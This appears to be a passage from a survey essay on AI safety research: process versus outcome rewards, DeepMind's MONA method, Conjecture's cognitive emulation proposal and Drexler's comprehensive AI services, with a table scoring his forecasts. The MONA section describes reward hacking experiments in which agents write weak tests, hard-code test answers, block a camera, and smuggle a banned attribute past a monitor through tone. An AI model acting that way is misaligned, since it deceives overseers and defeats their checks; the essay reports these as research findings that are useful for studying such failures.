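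R1-Zero, the first model in the project, instead learned from fixed rules. One rule checked the final answer, for instance by running a program against test cases, and another checked that the model put its reasoning between the right markers. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model discovers, an argument close to Sutton's.

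The same report supports part of Ought's case. DeepSeek had no reliable rule for scoring writing and similar tasks, so it used reward models trained on human preferences. It used these only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek described extending pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable grader as "an open challenge".

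DeepSeek's experience reflects one company's attempts and does not prove that step rewards cannot work at scale. Its objection to learned judges also applied to outcomes as well as steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* infers from OpenAI's earlier research that OpenAI's reasoning models probably used step rewards too, but OpenAI has not published the method.

### Step rewards in 2026

Research on step rewards has continued, partly because a single final score gives little guidance on the long tasks that agents now do. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) attributes the spread of outcome rewards to how easily developers can collect the labels.

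*VeriGate* (2026) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warn that models can exploit a learned judge of steps. Even a perfect judge would often struggle to score an agent's steps, since the value of opening a file may depend on what happens 50 actions later.

Several newer methods therefore rely less on the step judge. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026), step scores determine only where to make additional attempts, and the reward still comes from the outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned judgments with code that checks whether each operation's input and output match their declared types. Such checks are hard to game, but they cover only what someone has specified.

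Labels have also become easier to obtain. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has a model mark each step of a solution and then judge whether the final answer is right, but rewards only the final judgment. Checking the steps helps the model judge the answer correctly, so the step marks improve as well. A small model trained on only 3,200 labelled solutions did well on a standard test of finding errors. The method deliberately uses the effect that had surprised Uesato and colleagues four years earlier. Step checking has also spread beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, looks for faulty steps in biological laboratory protocols.

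### MONA: reward without hindsight

Google DeepMind ran the fullest test of foresight rewards in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

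Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because later rewards strengthen earlier actions. In state s it favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of discounted later rewards.

MONA removes the second term and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. Agents can still learn to carry out long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. This rules out the many process reward models whose step labels come from final answers.

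Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose also that its reward for the tests is 1.0 whether they are easy or thorough, but its reward for the program is 1.0 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because the total reward is 2.0 rather than 1.6. MONA updates the agent's choice of tests using only the reward for the tests, which is 1.0 either way, so training gives the agent no incentive to make them easier.

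Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent may therefore still have reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The experiments compared the two methods in three settings. In the main experiments, both methods received identical feedback, so they differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

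In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code. The test-writing reward measured whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

The second setting was a simulated loan office. An agent summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The agent then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without mentioning nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances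 favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary dwelt on her lack of disposable income. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In an early run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality. *MONA three month later* suggests that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly.

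The third setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. Training with MONA could also remove this behaviour from an agent that started with it.

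Another experiment in the loan setting shows the reason for the rule about approval. The researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and the hacking returned even though training was still short-sighted.

### The price of foresight

MONA keeps agents from learning some good strategies as well as bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend better monitoring instead. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

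It also does nothing about hacks that fit into one step. In some runs, the programming agent wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected result. Developers can limit this by making steps small enough to evaluate, but the steps might have to be extremely short for a very capable system.

Byrnes had made a more fundamental criticism in 2023. When he asked whether MONA was the same idea he had discussed, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, said it was and traced the idea to Paul Christiano. Byrnes agreed that the method solves the narrow problem of rewarding long-term power-seeking, but he had two other objections.

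His first concern was that the AI might acquire long-term goals anyway. Predicting the future helps an AI predict what an overseer will approve, since the overseer's expectations are somewhat related to what will happen. Training could therefore strengthen a preference about the future as a by-product. This would do no harm while the preference and the overseer's approval agreed, but they might conflict in a new situation, and a correction could come too late.

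His second objection concerned capability. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but the overseer can't know that without understanding most of the design. Because the AI's only goal is approval, the overseer must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar, not just confirm that a proposal is reasonable. Byrnes concluded that overseers would have to redo much of the project, and doubted that such an AI could achieve anything significant. Two years later, in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he still ruled out MONA mainly because of its effect on capability.

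Shah gave a partial answer in the discussion of *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah). An overseer watching an agent book a restaurant might wrongly approve a click on the menu. But the overseer also sees the history, so it can then approve going back and clicking on the booking page. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Shah took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

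Neither side has decisive evidence. MONA improved true performance in both language model settings, but each involved only two steps, an overseer could easily judge whether a test was correct, and neither setting resembled the aeroplane example. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives some reason for concern. In small trial runs on the grid, no hacking was observed under the best learned overseer, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under a perfect overseer. The study attributes the low rate to insufficient optimisation. The core MONA team moved on to other work without testing the method on realistic long tasks.

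### Ought's forecast and Elicit

Ought's concession about the two attractors was its most accurate forecast. In 2022 it considered process-based systems ahead, since most software used machine learning only for small, separate steps, but within three years companies were training research agents end to end. This mostly happened because developers trained single models that made many of the parts of a composed system unnecessary, rather than because they gradually optimised a composed system until its parts lost their meaning, as Ought had feared.

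Two of Ought's more hopeful expectations have fared worse. Ought thought that impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' preferences. OpenAI published such a result a year later, but DeepSeek's success with rewarding final answers encouraged outcome supervision instead. Ought also expected people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses once early advanced systems caused trouble. Reward hacking is now routine, and the usual response has been to patch the reward or add monitoring, though more serious trouble could still change that.

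Ought came to work mainly on Elicit, a research assistant for finding and reading scientific papers. Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation in 2023, led by Stuhlmüller and Byun. The systematic review tool it introduced in 2025 works much like the chain of calls for the iron question. It gathers papers, screens them against written criteria, extracts the same kinds of information from each and drafts a report. Users can edit the criteria and compare the extracted answers with quotations from the papers.

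People can inspect the steps, but the language models that carry them out come largely from other companies. This is closer to the future Vendrov described, in which many products share a few expensive general models, than to the one Ought pictured, in which people fully understand the components.

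## Cognitive emulation: systems limited to human-like reasoning

In February 2023, Conjecture proposed a kind of bounded system it called a CoEm, short for cognitive emulation. It wanted a CoEm to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It also wanted people to understand the system's components too, including as much as possible of what happens inside them.

That standard is stricter than readable code. Deep Blue would fail it, because people do not play by massive search.

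### What makes a system a CoEm

Conjecture wanted to emulate the logic of human reasoning rather than copy neurons. A step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gave the result that a person's reasoning would give and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which guards against unsafe uses of memory by default. A programmer who needs to switch the guard off has to mark that code "unsafe", so a reader knows where to look for problems.

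Conjecture wanted to track Magic in the same way. Most modern machine learning counts as Magic, as does much human intuition. Developers would use it only where they had to, and record where and why. In the iron review, the code that rejects a paper after a "no" contains no Magic, but the model's judgment that a trial has a high risk of bias does. A CoEm designer might replace that judgment with narrower questions, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and how many patients dropped out. Finding the answers in the paper would still take some Magic, but less of the reasoning would be hidden.

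The argument for safety has four steps:

1. Developers can build useful systems from human-like steps with little Magic.
2. Because they understand the steps, they can tell in advance what the system will be unable to do. With GPT-3, by contrast, users were still finding new abilities and new ways of failing long after its release.
3. Laws and institutions work tolerably well for beings with human abilities, so they will also work for systems that stay in that range.
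4. Such systems can do enough, for example in alignment research, to get humanity through the dangerous period before anyone builds AGI (AI with general human-level ability or more).

Conjecture also expected a CoEm to be easy to direct. People can devote themselves to nearly any goal, and some spend years shaving seconds off a video game record. Conjecture thought it could reproduce this flexibility while leaving out most human emotions, values and desires. It did not claim to prevent deliberate misuse.

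### Brain emulation and factored cognition

A brain emulation, or *em*, would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Its supporters trust it because they trust the copying process. If the scan is faithful, the em will act as the person would, even though nobody can understand how the simulation works. The reason to trust a CoEm, by contrast, is that people can understand the finished system.

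Factored cognition is closer to cognitive emulation, and Conjecture named Ought among the groups with similar ideas. But Ought set no upper limit on what its short-lived workers could achieve together, and it could treat each worker as a black box. Conjecture wanted to look inside the components and limit what the whole system could do. A tree of 111,111 workspaces counts as factored cognition, but no human reasons that way, and the tree's abilities might go far beyond the human range.

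### Replacing everyone in a bank

Under the proposal's test, it should be possible to replace the people in any arrangement with CoEms without breaking the arrangement or drastically changing its behaviour. Conjecture called this a good way to tell a real CoEm from "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

If a CoEm replaces one clerk who checks application forms at a bank with 200 employees, the bank will probably carry on as before, but replacing all 200 is much harder.

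One difficulty is that copies of the same CoEm can share errors. Suppose large payments need two signatures, and each signatory misses 5 percent of forged invoices. If the signatories are two people whose mistakes are independent, 0.25 percent of forgeries get through. If they are two copies of one CoEm that miss the same forgeries, 5 percent get through, even though each copy is as accurate as the person it replaced.

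Motives also constrain what people do. A clerk whose manager tells her to falsify the accounts may refuse because she is ashamed or afraid of prison. Conjecture hoped to build CoEms without most such feelings, but a footnote to the same proposal lists emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among the unstated assumptions behind laws. A bank staffed by CoEms without these constraints would lose some of its safeguards against misconduct, but including them would make the CoEms harder to direct.

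If the CoEms work a hundred times as fast as the old staff, the bank as a whole may exceed the human range even if each CoEm stays within it. Conjecture could hardly forbid running CoEms this fast, since it wanted them to speed up alignment research enormously.

A whole organisation would therefore probably fail the test, unless designers gave its CoEms varied habits, the relevant motives and a human pace. Later descriptions avoid this problem by keeping people involved. For example, the system in Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) has a person in the loop and builds a separate module for each human-level task, so the test would apply to one role at a time.

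Passing the test would also prove little, because a trained agent with aims of its own might imitate 200 employees convincingly for years. Developers have to look inside a system to find out whether it acts for human reasons, but they can't interpret the part called Magic.

### From building blocks to a programming language

The 2023 introduction lists four things to avoid: scaling models without limit, autonomous agents or swarms, big black boxes, and end-to-end optimisation of a system's behaviour. In February 2024, Connor Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, described the company's alternative in *2 Years*, written for its second anniversary (Leahy, 2024). He wrote that Conjecture broke cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks. It used fine-tuning, artificially generated training data and scaffolds to make hybrids of language models and ordinary software perform each block with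 "perfect accuracy", then composed the blocks into larger tasks. The resulting system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

Leahy wrote that a CoEm that can do a task once can do it any number of times without fault. No amount of testing can establish this. If a block passes 10,000 tests without an error, the 95 percent bound (3 divided by the number of tests) still allows a failure rate of up to 0.03 percent. A chain of ten such blocks could fail about three times in a thousand runs. Programmers can sometimes prove ordinary code correct, but these blocks also contained language models. The later million-step run on the Tower of Hanoi needed voting among model calls because single calls sometimes fail.

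Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, set out a longer plan that December. They wanted to treat AI as software for jobs that a manager could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. The plan had five phases, some of which overlapped:

1. Infrastructure. A platform called Tactics turned short programs into online services. The sample program was a single line asking a model for a random fluffy mammal.
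2. A programming language, CTAC, with model calls built in. It borrowed ideas from Ltac, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, in which a program can try a method and restore the earlier state if the method fails. CTAC was still an early proof of concept.
3. Horizontal scaling, which means covering more tasks of about the same difficulty.
4. Vertical scaling, which means making the parts capable of harder tasks.
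5. CoEm itself, in programs that emulate human thinking. One goal was to capture the tricks for finding proofs that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth.

The third phase was modeled on Voyager, another group's system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes small programs, called skills, instead of acting in the game directly, and later skills can reuse earlier ones. The system's new abilities are therefore code, which a person can review before it runs, pause while it runs or trace afterwards. Each skill was readable, but the collection was turning into a mess. Alongside a sensible skill for making a chest, Leahy and Alfour found others with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Preventing this kind of decay was the main problem of the phase.

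The fourth phase dealt with what code can't easily hold, such as a writing style. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it had inferred, and undo the lesson if the inference was wrong. But they acknowledged that nobody can know everything an existing model has learned, and that reverse engineering it "seems hopeless". Their ideal solution was an "Empty Language Model", which developers would train on patterns of language and reasoning without facts before adding facts under supervision. They called this too expensive and worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. They reported significant progress but gave no results.

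This gap was serious because, without an Empty Language Model, even a tidy CTAC program would still call a model full of Magic, and the developers could not rule out abilities they had not found. In the discussion that followed, Leahy said he was most confident in the first three phases, which would produce better tools for building composed systems. The proposal's distinctive claims, about knowing what a model has learned and keeping its reasoning human-like, belonged to the last two. In February Leahy had presented CoEm as a breakthrough already on its way to customers, but the December roadmap put it last and called that part speculation.

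### Objections and replies

Wei Dai disputed the third step of the safety argument, the claim that people know how to build safe and beneficial systems in the human range. He pointed to corporations whose leaders were racing to build AI, and to AI safety organisations that had joined in. He also quoted Conjecture's explanation that it was withholding technical details because most other developers were racing.

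Conjecture argued that humanity has long experience of where human thinking works tolerably, or at least where its damage stays within acceptable limits, though it did not regard people as inherently safe. This supports the conclusion that CoEms would fail in familiar ways, which is weaker than the claim that they would be safe. A company staffed by CoEms could still join a race. The damage people do is also limited partly because they are few and work slowly, and these limits need not apply to software.

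Three other readers questioned the second step. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but perhaps not what the same brain will do at thirty. Likewise, understanding what a CoEm can do now might not show what it will be able to do later. This objection is stronger against a system that keeps learning than against one whose weights and code stay fixed. The same readers also doubted that people are easy to direct. An employer can pay a worker to act differently, but it is very hard to change what an equally clever neighbour ultimately wants.

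They also asked for basic details, including what the building blocks were and how Conjecture meant to reduce Magic. Conjecture had said that publishing such details might help its competitors build dangerous systems. This reason is coherent, but the secrecy prevented outsiders from testing the idea or using parts of it in their own systems. Conjecture answered some of these questions nearly two years later by describing Tactics and CTAC in its roadmap, but it postponed explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it.

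One critic of the roadmap argued that developers often gain capability by giving up legibility, and that this could happen to CoEms too. Leahy replied that anyone who gives up legibility is no longer following the approach, though he admitted this wasn't a very interesting answer. He added that building illegible systems is a political choice for governments to deal with. The critic thought the line between legible and illegible systems was too blurred, and the rewards for crossing it too large, to rely on that. Companies' turn to end-to-end training supports the critic's point about rewards. Leahy's reply makes CoEm's success depend on government action, but gives no technical reason to expect legible systems to be as capable as illegible ones.

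The same critic asked how CoEm would keep an advanced system's goals stable or ensure that people could interrupt it. Leahy hoped to make such problems irrelevant by having developers build a different system whenever they couldn't be sure how a design would behave. He also suspected that "goals" and "agents" were crude descriptions that engineers would no longer need once they understood the mechanism, much as a full account of someone's cells might replace psychology. The critic answered that a crude description can remain correct even after a more precise one is found, as Newton's physics does for most purposes. A developer who understood every part of a system would still want to know whether it would resist being switched off.

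Another reader worried that somebody else might reach AGI first while Conjecture built its careful system. Leahy agreed that the situation was bad. He wrote that he would have chosen a far more rigorous plan with unlimited money and 200 years, and that he regarded CoEm as the minimum that would let developers do proper science.

### Conjecture after the roadmap

Conjecture published very little about CoEm after 2024. In September 2025 the newest article listed on its website was still the December 2024 roadmap. The company had built Tactics and an early CTAC, and Leahy had reported work with a first group of business customers. But none of its accounts of CoEm from February 2023 to the roadmap contains a benchmark score, an error rate or a customer's results. It is unclear from these accounts whether any system met Leahy's standard of perfect accuracy or whether anyone ran the replacement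 test.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture, which he had founded with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, was winding down. He moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* describes him as its US Executive Director, now focused on policy.

Leahy was already doing a lot of outreach to British policymakers while running Conjecture, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The roadmap also depended on policy, since he and Alfour assumed throughout that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Leahy wrote in the discussion that technical alignment research would be irrelevant if nothing stopped reckless developers.

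## Comprehensive AI services and how its predictions scored

Conjecture's plan required developers to stop short of superintelligence. Eric Drexler had argued in 2019 that they could get superintelligent abilities from AI without building a superintelligent agent, and he expected much of the industry to take this approach for commercial reasons. His report contains forecasts about what ordinary developers would do, which readers can now compare with nearly eight years of events.

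### What an AI service is

In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and an *AI service* is a system that works within those bounds. In machine translation, one of his main examples, the system receives a text, returns a translation, and stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but extra money or protection from shutdown would not improve the translation.

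This is his answer to *instrumental convergence*, the argument that agents with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gather resources. Drexler recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, pointed out to him that a machine whose only aim was to play the best possible chess could serve that aim by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. But a system with a bounded task would only waste resources by acting this way, however intelligent it was, and developers who optimise it for speed and economy would tend to remove the waste.

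Drexler uses *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS, to mean a state in which services cover practically every task, including building new services. No single service has to be generally intelligent. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One service would ask the staff what they need, others would propose, build and test designs, and others would monitor the finished software and collect complaints. The systems that developed the scheduler would not run the theatres themselves, and the scheduler could not develop AI systems.

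Drexler contrasted this with what he called an AGI agent, a single opaque system that contains all these abilities, pursues goals in the world and improves by modifying itself. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time assumed advanced AI would take this form.

### Forecast and advice

Drexler thought his model described where AI was heading and how developers should build it. If AI develops differently, that is evidence against his prediction but not necessarily against his advice.

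The description starts from the argument that progress in AI will let people automate all human tasks, a piece at a time, including any part of AI research that still needs people. AI will therefore eventually be able to take over all of AI research. This could produce the runaway progress called an *intelligence explosion*, but with stable systems building other stable systems and none rewriting itself. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves open whether hundreds of specialised tools or one general agent would do the research. Drexler favoured the tools because he also thought specialised parts were easier to build, test and reuse, so developers would have little reason to pack everything into one agent.

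He advised developers to test each fixed version of a system before releasing it, to limit the information and computing power it receives, and to have independent systems criticise its work. He also argued that people should keep making the strategic decisions. The need for speed in a market or a battle may push them to hand over tactical control, but quality matters more than speed in strategy, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

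One piece of this advice has a simple mathematical form. Suppose an adviser's message *m* recommends a plan worth V if the client adopts it, and nothing changes otherwise. If the client adopts it with probability p(*m*), developers could train the adviser to maximise

p(*m*) × V.

Drexler warns against training an adviser to maximise p(*m*) × V, the probability that the client accepts the advice multiplied by the value of following it, because this rewards the adviser for raising p(*m*) by manipulation. He would have developers maximise V alone. For example, suppose one plan is worth 10 and clients accept it half the time when it is described honestly. Another is worth 8, but a slick description gets clients to accept it 90 percent of the time. The first rule scores the plans 5 and 7.2, so the adviser learns to give the slick description. The second scores them 10 and 8, which favours the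 better plan. Drexler added that competition might still defeat the second rule, since the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one.

He considered it fortunate that he was recommending the same kind of development he predicted, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when these fit what they are already doing. If the industry developed AI differently, his advice might still be good, but developers would have to give something up to follow it.

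Drexler also did not think a world of services would be safe by default, because services could help criminals, make products more addictive and make dangerous agents easier to build. He expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it, and wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Both remarks make some of his predictions harder to score.

### Ngo's dilemma

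The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He saw a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, which advocated precise manufacturing instead of machines that copy themselves. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. He objected to the rest of the model because services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

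Ngo used his own essay as an example of why weak services are hard to combine. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He did not object to modules, but thought a system would be uncompetitive if people had to specify, or even understand, what each module did. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service. He also expected many services to need the same mental faculties, so it would be efficient to merge them into one system, especially one that could learn new tasks quickly. He wrote this in January 2019, and it describes well how companies later used large language models.

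Ngo's main worry about powerful services was whatever coordinates them. An overseer that allocates work on a large scale needs broad knowledge and has to follow complex plans for a long time. Competition would also displace people. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, a company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and it may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer itself out of bounded services, and Rohin Shah, who had summarised the report, said he would make that argument too. The remaining disagreement is about how much ability a system loses when people divide it up, which is also the question in factored cognition.

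Shah doubted that executives would disappear so easily. He compared them to drivers using Google Maps, who nearly always follow the suggested route but still check that it doesn't lead down a closed road. Ngo replied that such executives would in effect be a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive.

The dispute affects where researchers should spend their effort. Ngo noted that cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. He thought unified agents were the larger risk even if services arrived first. He later told Shah that if such agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the bigger threat once the chance of anyone building them exceeds 10 percent.

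Wei Dai raised the problem of the order in which services arrive, which Drexler's report hardly discusses. Many dangerous services may well come first because they need only narrow technical skill, while services that reduce risk, particularly by making up for human weaknesses, seem to need general reasoning.

### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could remain a tool that computes and advises, as a map program does, while people carry out every action. Drexler's proposal differs because his services may act, but Gwern's reasons apply to any plan that keeps systems narrow and people in charge.

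Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps become faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. In chess played by teams of people and programs, people at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, by his account, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice, as when they use driving directions to reach a destination.

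The other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to look something up. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent never performs worse than a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting is useless. The agent can match the tool by declining to act, and do better by acting when that helps. The proof covers only performance, so a buyer who wants predictable costs may still prefer the tool, as companies that process invoices often do.

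A later reply to Gwern argued that most of an AI system's intellectual ability comes from learning to predict fixed data, so agency would be a small addition to large passive models. Results since then favour Gwern's position more than the reply suggested, because Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both made large gains through reinforcement learning. But both companies started with models already trained on huge collections of text.

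### A rule for scoring

Lists of hits and misses are a poor way to judge a forecaster. When people reassessed Drexler's report in 2023, one participant warned that a forecast deserves credit only relative to what others were predicting. The forecast that AI would still use deep learning, for instance, deserves little credit. Matthew Barnett, whose essay on the report had started the discussion, agreed and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

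Some of Drexler's claims can't be tested. He wrote that the "C" in CAIS means practically the same as the "G" in AGI. By that definition, comprehensive services can do anything a general agent can, so no event could show that they fall short. A useful test has to look at what developers built and how they built it.

A claim counts as *held* if events up to late 2026 match it and could plausibly have gone the other way. It counts as *partly held* if one substantial part matches and another does not. It counts as *failed* if developers mostly did the opposite, and as *untested* if the situation it describes has not arisen.

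The table also gives separate scores for two senses of "agent". Drexler uses the word to mean a self-modifying system with open-ended goals of its own. The looser sense common in 2026 includes any trained agent.

| Claim in 2019 | What would count for it | What would count against it | Score, Drexler's sense | Score, any trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will automate AI research without a self-modifying agent | AI does more and more research, and each version stays fixed in use | Progress comes from a system that rewrites itself | Held | Partly held |
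| Learning stays separate from use | Companies train centrally and release fixed weights | Systems in use keep changing their own weights | Held | Held |
| Specialised systems, not one general system, provide the services | Separately trained systems lead in their own fields | One model leads in many fields | Failed | Failed |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Developers and customers show little interest | Developers invest heavily and customers pay | Untested | Failed |
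| Putting general ability into one system is the more complex route | Composed systems reach broad ability first | A single model gets there first, with less design work | Failed | Failed |
| Broad systems coordinate narrower ones | The best broad systems have parts with distinct skills | One undifferentiated model does nearly everything | Partly held | Partly held |
| AI can learn to predict human approval | Developers find such models good enough to use | The models prove too crude | Held | Held |
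| Oversight need not slow rapid AI progress | Research runs very fast while people guide and monitor it | Developers drop oversight to gain speed | Untested | Untested |

### Research without self-modification

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are good evidence for the first claim. Its agents did nearly half of the few-hour research tasks without human help and without rewriting their own weights. Drexler's claim was a risky prediction when he made it, because many earlier writers had expected a single system to improve itself from within.

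The predictions score lower if trained agents are counted. Drexler wrote that agents would be useful products of AI research but not necessary components of it, and he expected diverse, specialised tools to do the work. OpenAI's researchers instead rely on general coding agents. A model that helps to train its successor could also be said to modify itself, although this stretches the term because people still choose the aims of the new training run and approve the result. That distinction will weaken if people approve more results while examining them less.

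Drexler's claim about learning has held up best. He observed that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and experts intelligent for what they can do. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a model, fixing its weights and releasing copies. Drexler illustrated the advantage with 100,000 self-driving cars that share one program. If the company promptly corrects each error after its first occurrence, any particular car has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the first to run into a given error.

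Two developments qualify this. Agents now keep notes and to-do lists, so a system's behaviour can change over a long run while its weights stay the same. Companies have also come to rely heavily on end-to-end training since 2023, when Drexler was reassured that language models had acquired broad knowledge from text without acting in any environment. He thought this reduced the need for extensive reinforcement learning, which he considered more hazardous. End-to-end training still takes place before release, but it is much closer to the kind of learning he had hoped developers could avoid.

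### One model for many services

In 2019 Drexler thought it implausible that developers would get the best results by training one system for both witty conversation and skilful driving. He found it "difficult to imagine" what generalisation across the whole range of human knowledge could mean within a single system. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month later. By 2023 a single language model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions.

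Barnett's essay explained the economics with invented figures. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only $1.099 trillion. General models that developers can adapt this way are called *foundation models*, and Barnett thought their absence was the main thing to correct in the 2019 report.

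Specialisation still happens, but at a later stage, when a company fine-tunes a general model for one job or shrinks it to save money. The result is a service in Drexler's sense, since he defined services by what they do and deliberately left out how they work. But he was wrong about how developers would build them, and the error affects safety. Services in unrelated parts of the economy are now built on a few models and can inherit the same flaw, whereas separately developed services would be less likely to fail together.

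Drexler argued that putting general ability inside one system only hides its complexity. This claim failed for a related reason. The finished network may hide complexity, but training produces its internal structure, so engineers do not have to design it. METR's tests of simple and elaborate scaffolds are consistent with this. Drexler also argued that self-improvement would be harder to build inside a single agent, but nobody has tested this.

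### The demand for agents

The claim that general agents offer no compelling value depends most on definitions. Drexler meant self-modifying agents, which he argued comprehensive services would make pointless. Companies don't sell such agents, and services are not yet comprehensive, so strictly speaking the claim has not been tested. One early critic questioned the reasoning, suggesting that the chance to take over the world before anyone else was prepared would be enough motive for many people to build such agents.

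But Ngo's summary, which he revised after Drexler's comments, included a broader forecast that there would be little demand for unified systems that carry out large tasks autonomously, because combinations of services would do as well or better. That forecast has failed. OpenAI and Moonshot AI both offer agents that plan and act on their own for long stretches. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence, gives the commercial explanation that users want agents and building them makes business sense.

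Drexler's report allowed for agents with bounded tasks and predicted that AGI would probably arrive unless people prevented it, so he did not consider agents impossible or unlikely. But his forecast that incentives to build general agents would be weak still failed.

### Division of labour

Drexler based his claim about coordination on human organisations. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, engineers and sales staff, who need to know little about one another's work, and its managers coordinate them without mastering every field. He expected broad AI systems to have the same structure because it comes from the tasks.

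Agent swarms look like a collection of specialised services while they run, but the sub-agents in Moonshot AI's system run on closely related general models, and each is specialised only for as long as it has its instructions. They are therefore more likely to make the same mistakes than an accountant and a chemist, who have learned different things.

Drexler also cited a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few of thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts started with the same design and specialised as the whole system was trained together. This is real division of labour, but it weakens the link between structure and safety because nobody assigned the experts their roles.

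### Predicting approval

The AI researcher Stuart Russell remarked that almost everything people have written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler concluded that AI systems could learn from news, novels, law and advice columns to predict what people would approve of. He suggested testing such a predictor by inviting the public to fool it with difficult cases, then training it on the cases it got wrong.

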